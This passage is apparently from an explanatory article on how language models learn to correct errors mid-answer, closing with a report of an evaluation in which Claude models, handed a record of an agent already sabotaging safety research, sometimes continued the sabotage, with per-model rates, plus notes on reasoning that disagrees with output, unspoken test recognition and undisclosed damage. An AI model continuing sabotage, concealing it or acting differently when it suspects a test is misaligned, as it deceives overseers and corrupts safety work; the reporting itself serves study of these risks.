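One likely reason is that a planted error is often text the model would probably not have written, so the model can learn to react to improbable text. Its own errors are mostly text it rated as probable, so a check for improbable text will miss them.

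Lyu and colleagues' analysis suggests another reason. A correction usually opens with a stock phrase, and the first word of that phrase is the hardest to predict. Training therefore strongly affects whether the model writes "However" or "Wait" but only weakly affects the rest of the phrase, which follows almost automatically. This is enough if the correction is a refusal, because the model can already continue one. In a calculation, the difficult part comes after the phrase. A model can learn to announce a correction long before it learns to make one, which would fit McKenzie and colleagues' finding that training produced more restarts without a higher success rate.

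Planted errors can still help. Ye and colleagues got their large gain from planted errors alone, but their models saw them throughout initial training, each followed by the correct next step. Wu and colleagues' models saw planted errors in fine-tuning and learned little from them. Peng and colleagues planted the flaw but left the repair to the model and rewarded the result. Across these studies, how much practice the model gets at finding a good continuation seems to matter more than who wrote the error.

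Researchers can also collect real errors. In *Can LLMs Learn From Mistakes?*, An, Ma and colleagues took faulty reasoning from models, had GPT-4 find and correct the mistakes, and fine-tuned open models on the results. Such a collection is more realistic, but it is fixed, while a model's errors change as it learns. Reinforcement learning can address the current errors because the model continually produces new answers during training.

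### Tests of current models

Most of these experiments used small models, many of them now old. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 includes a more recent test. The UK AI Security Institute gave Claude models the role of an AI research agent and a record of work in which the agent had already begun to sabotage safety research. The institute says the test checks whether the model "surfaces and corrects these previous problems" or actively continues the sabotage.

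| Model | Actively continued the sabotage | Reasoning and output disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.1% | 1.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.8% | 5.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.8% | 2.7% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 1.7% | 5.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 13.6% | 15.6% |

Opus 5 continued in 2 of 1,482 samples. With so few cases, the true rate could be around 0.5% even if the samples were independent. Mythos 5 continued about 100 times as often, a difference far too large to be chance. It also continued roughly eight times as often as the earlier Mythos Preview, so newer models from the same developer do not reliably recover better.

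The institute considers this evidence less direct than tests in which the model starts from nothing, because a model may never face such a record in real use. A model could face one, though, if it took over work that another had begun. The test also covers only research sabotage. When asked, all the models could tell the institute's tests from real use. Opus 5 mentioned that it might be in a test in only 2.8% of these samples, but it may have recognised the test in others without saying so.

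A model that rarely continues earlier sabotage may still leave the damage in place and move on to other work without telling anyone. The institute's findings in the system card don't include how often Opus 5 disclosed or repaired the sabotage.

They also don't cover harmful answers in conversation. Anthropic's own audit measures how Opus 5 behaves after a tester has inserted complete harmful turns in its voice. But responding to a finished turn means starting a new answer, which is easier than abandoning one halfway through. The audit also reports average scores on a scale up to 10, so it does not show how often Opus 5 would turn back in the middle of a harmful answer. Since Opus 4.6, Anthropic has generally not let outside users start an answer for its models to complete, so most outside researchers cannot test this themselves.
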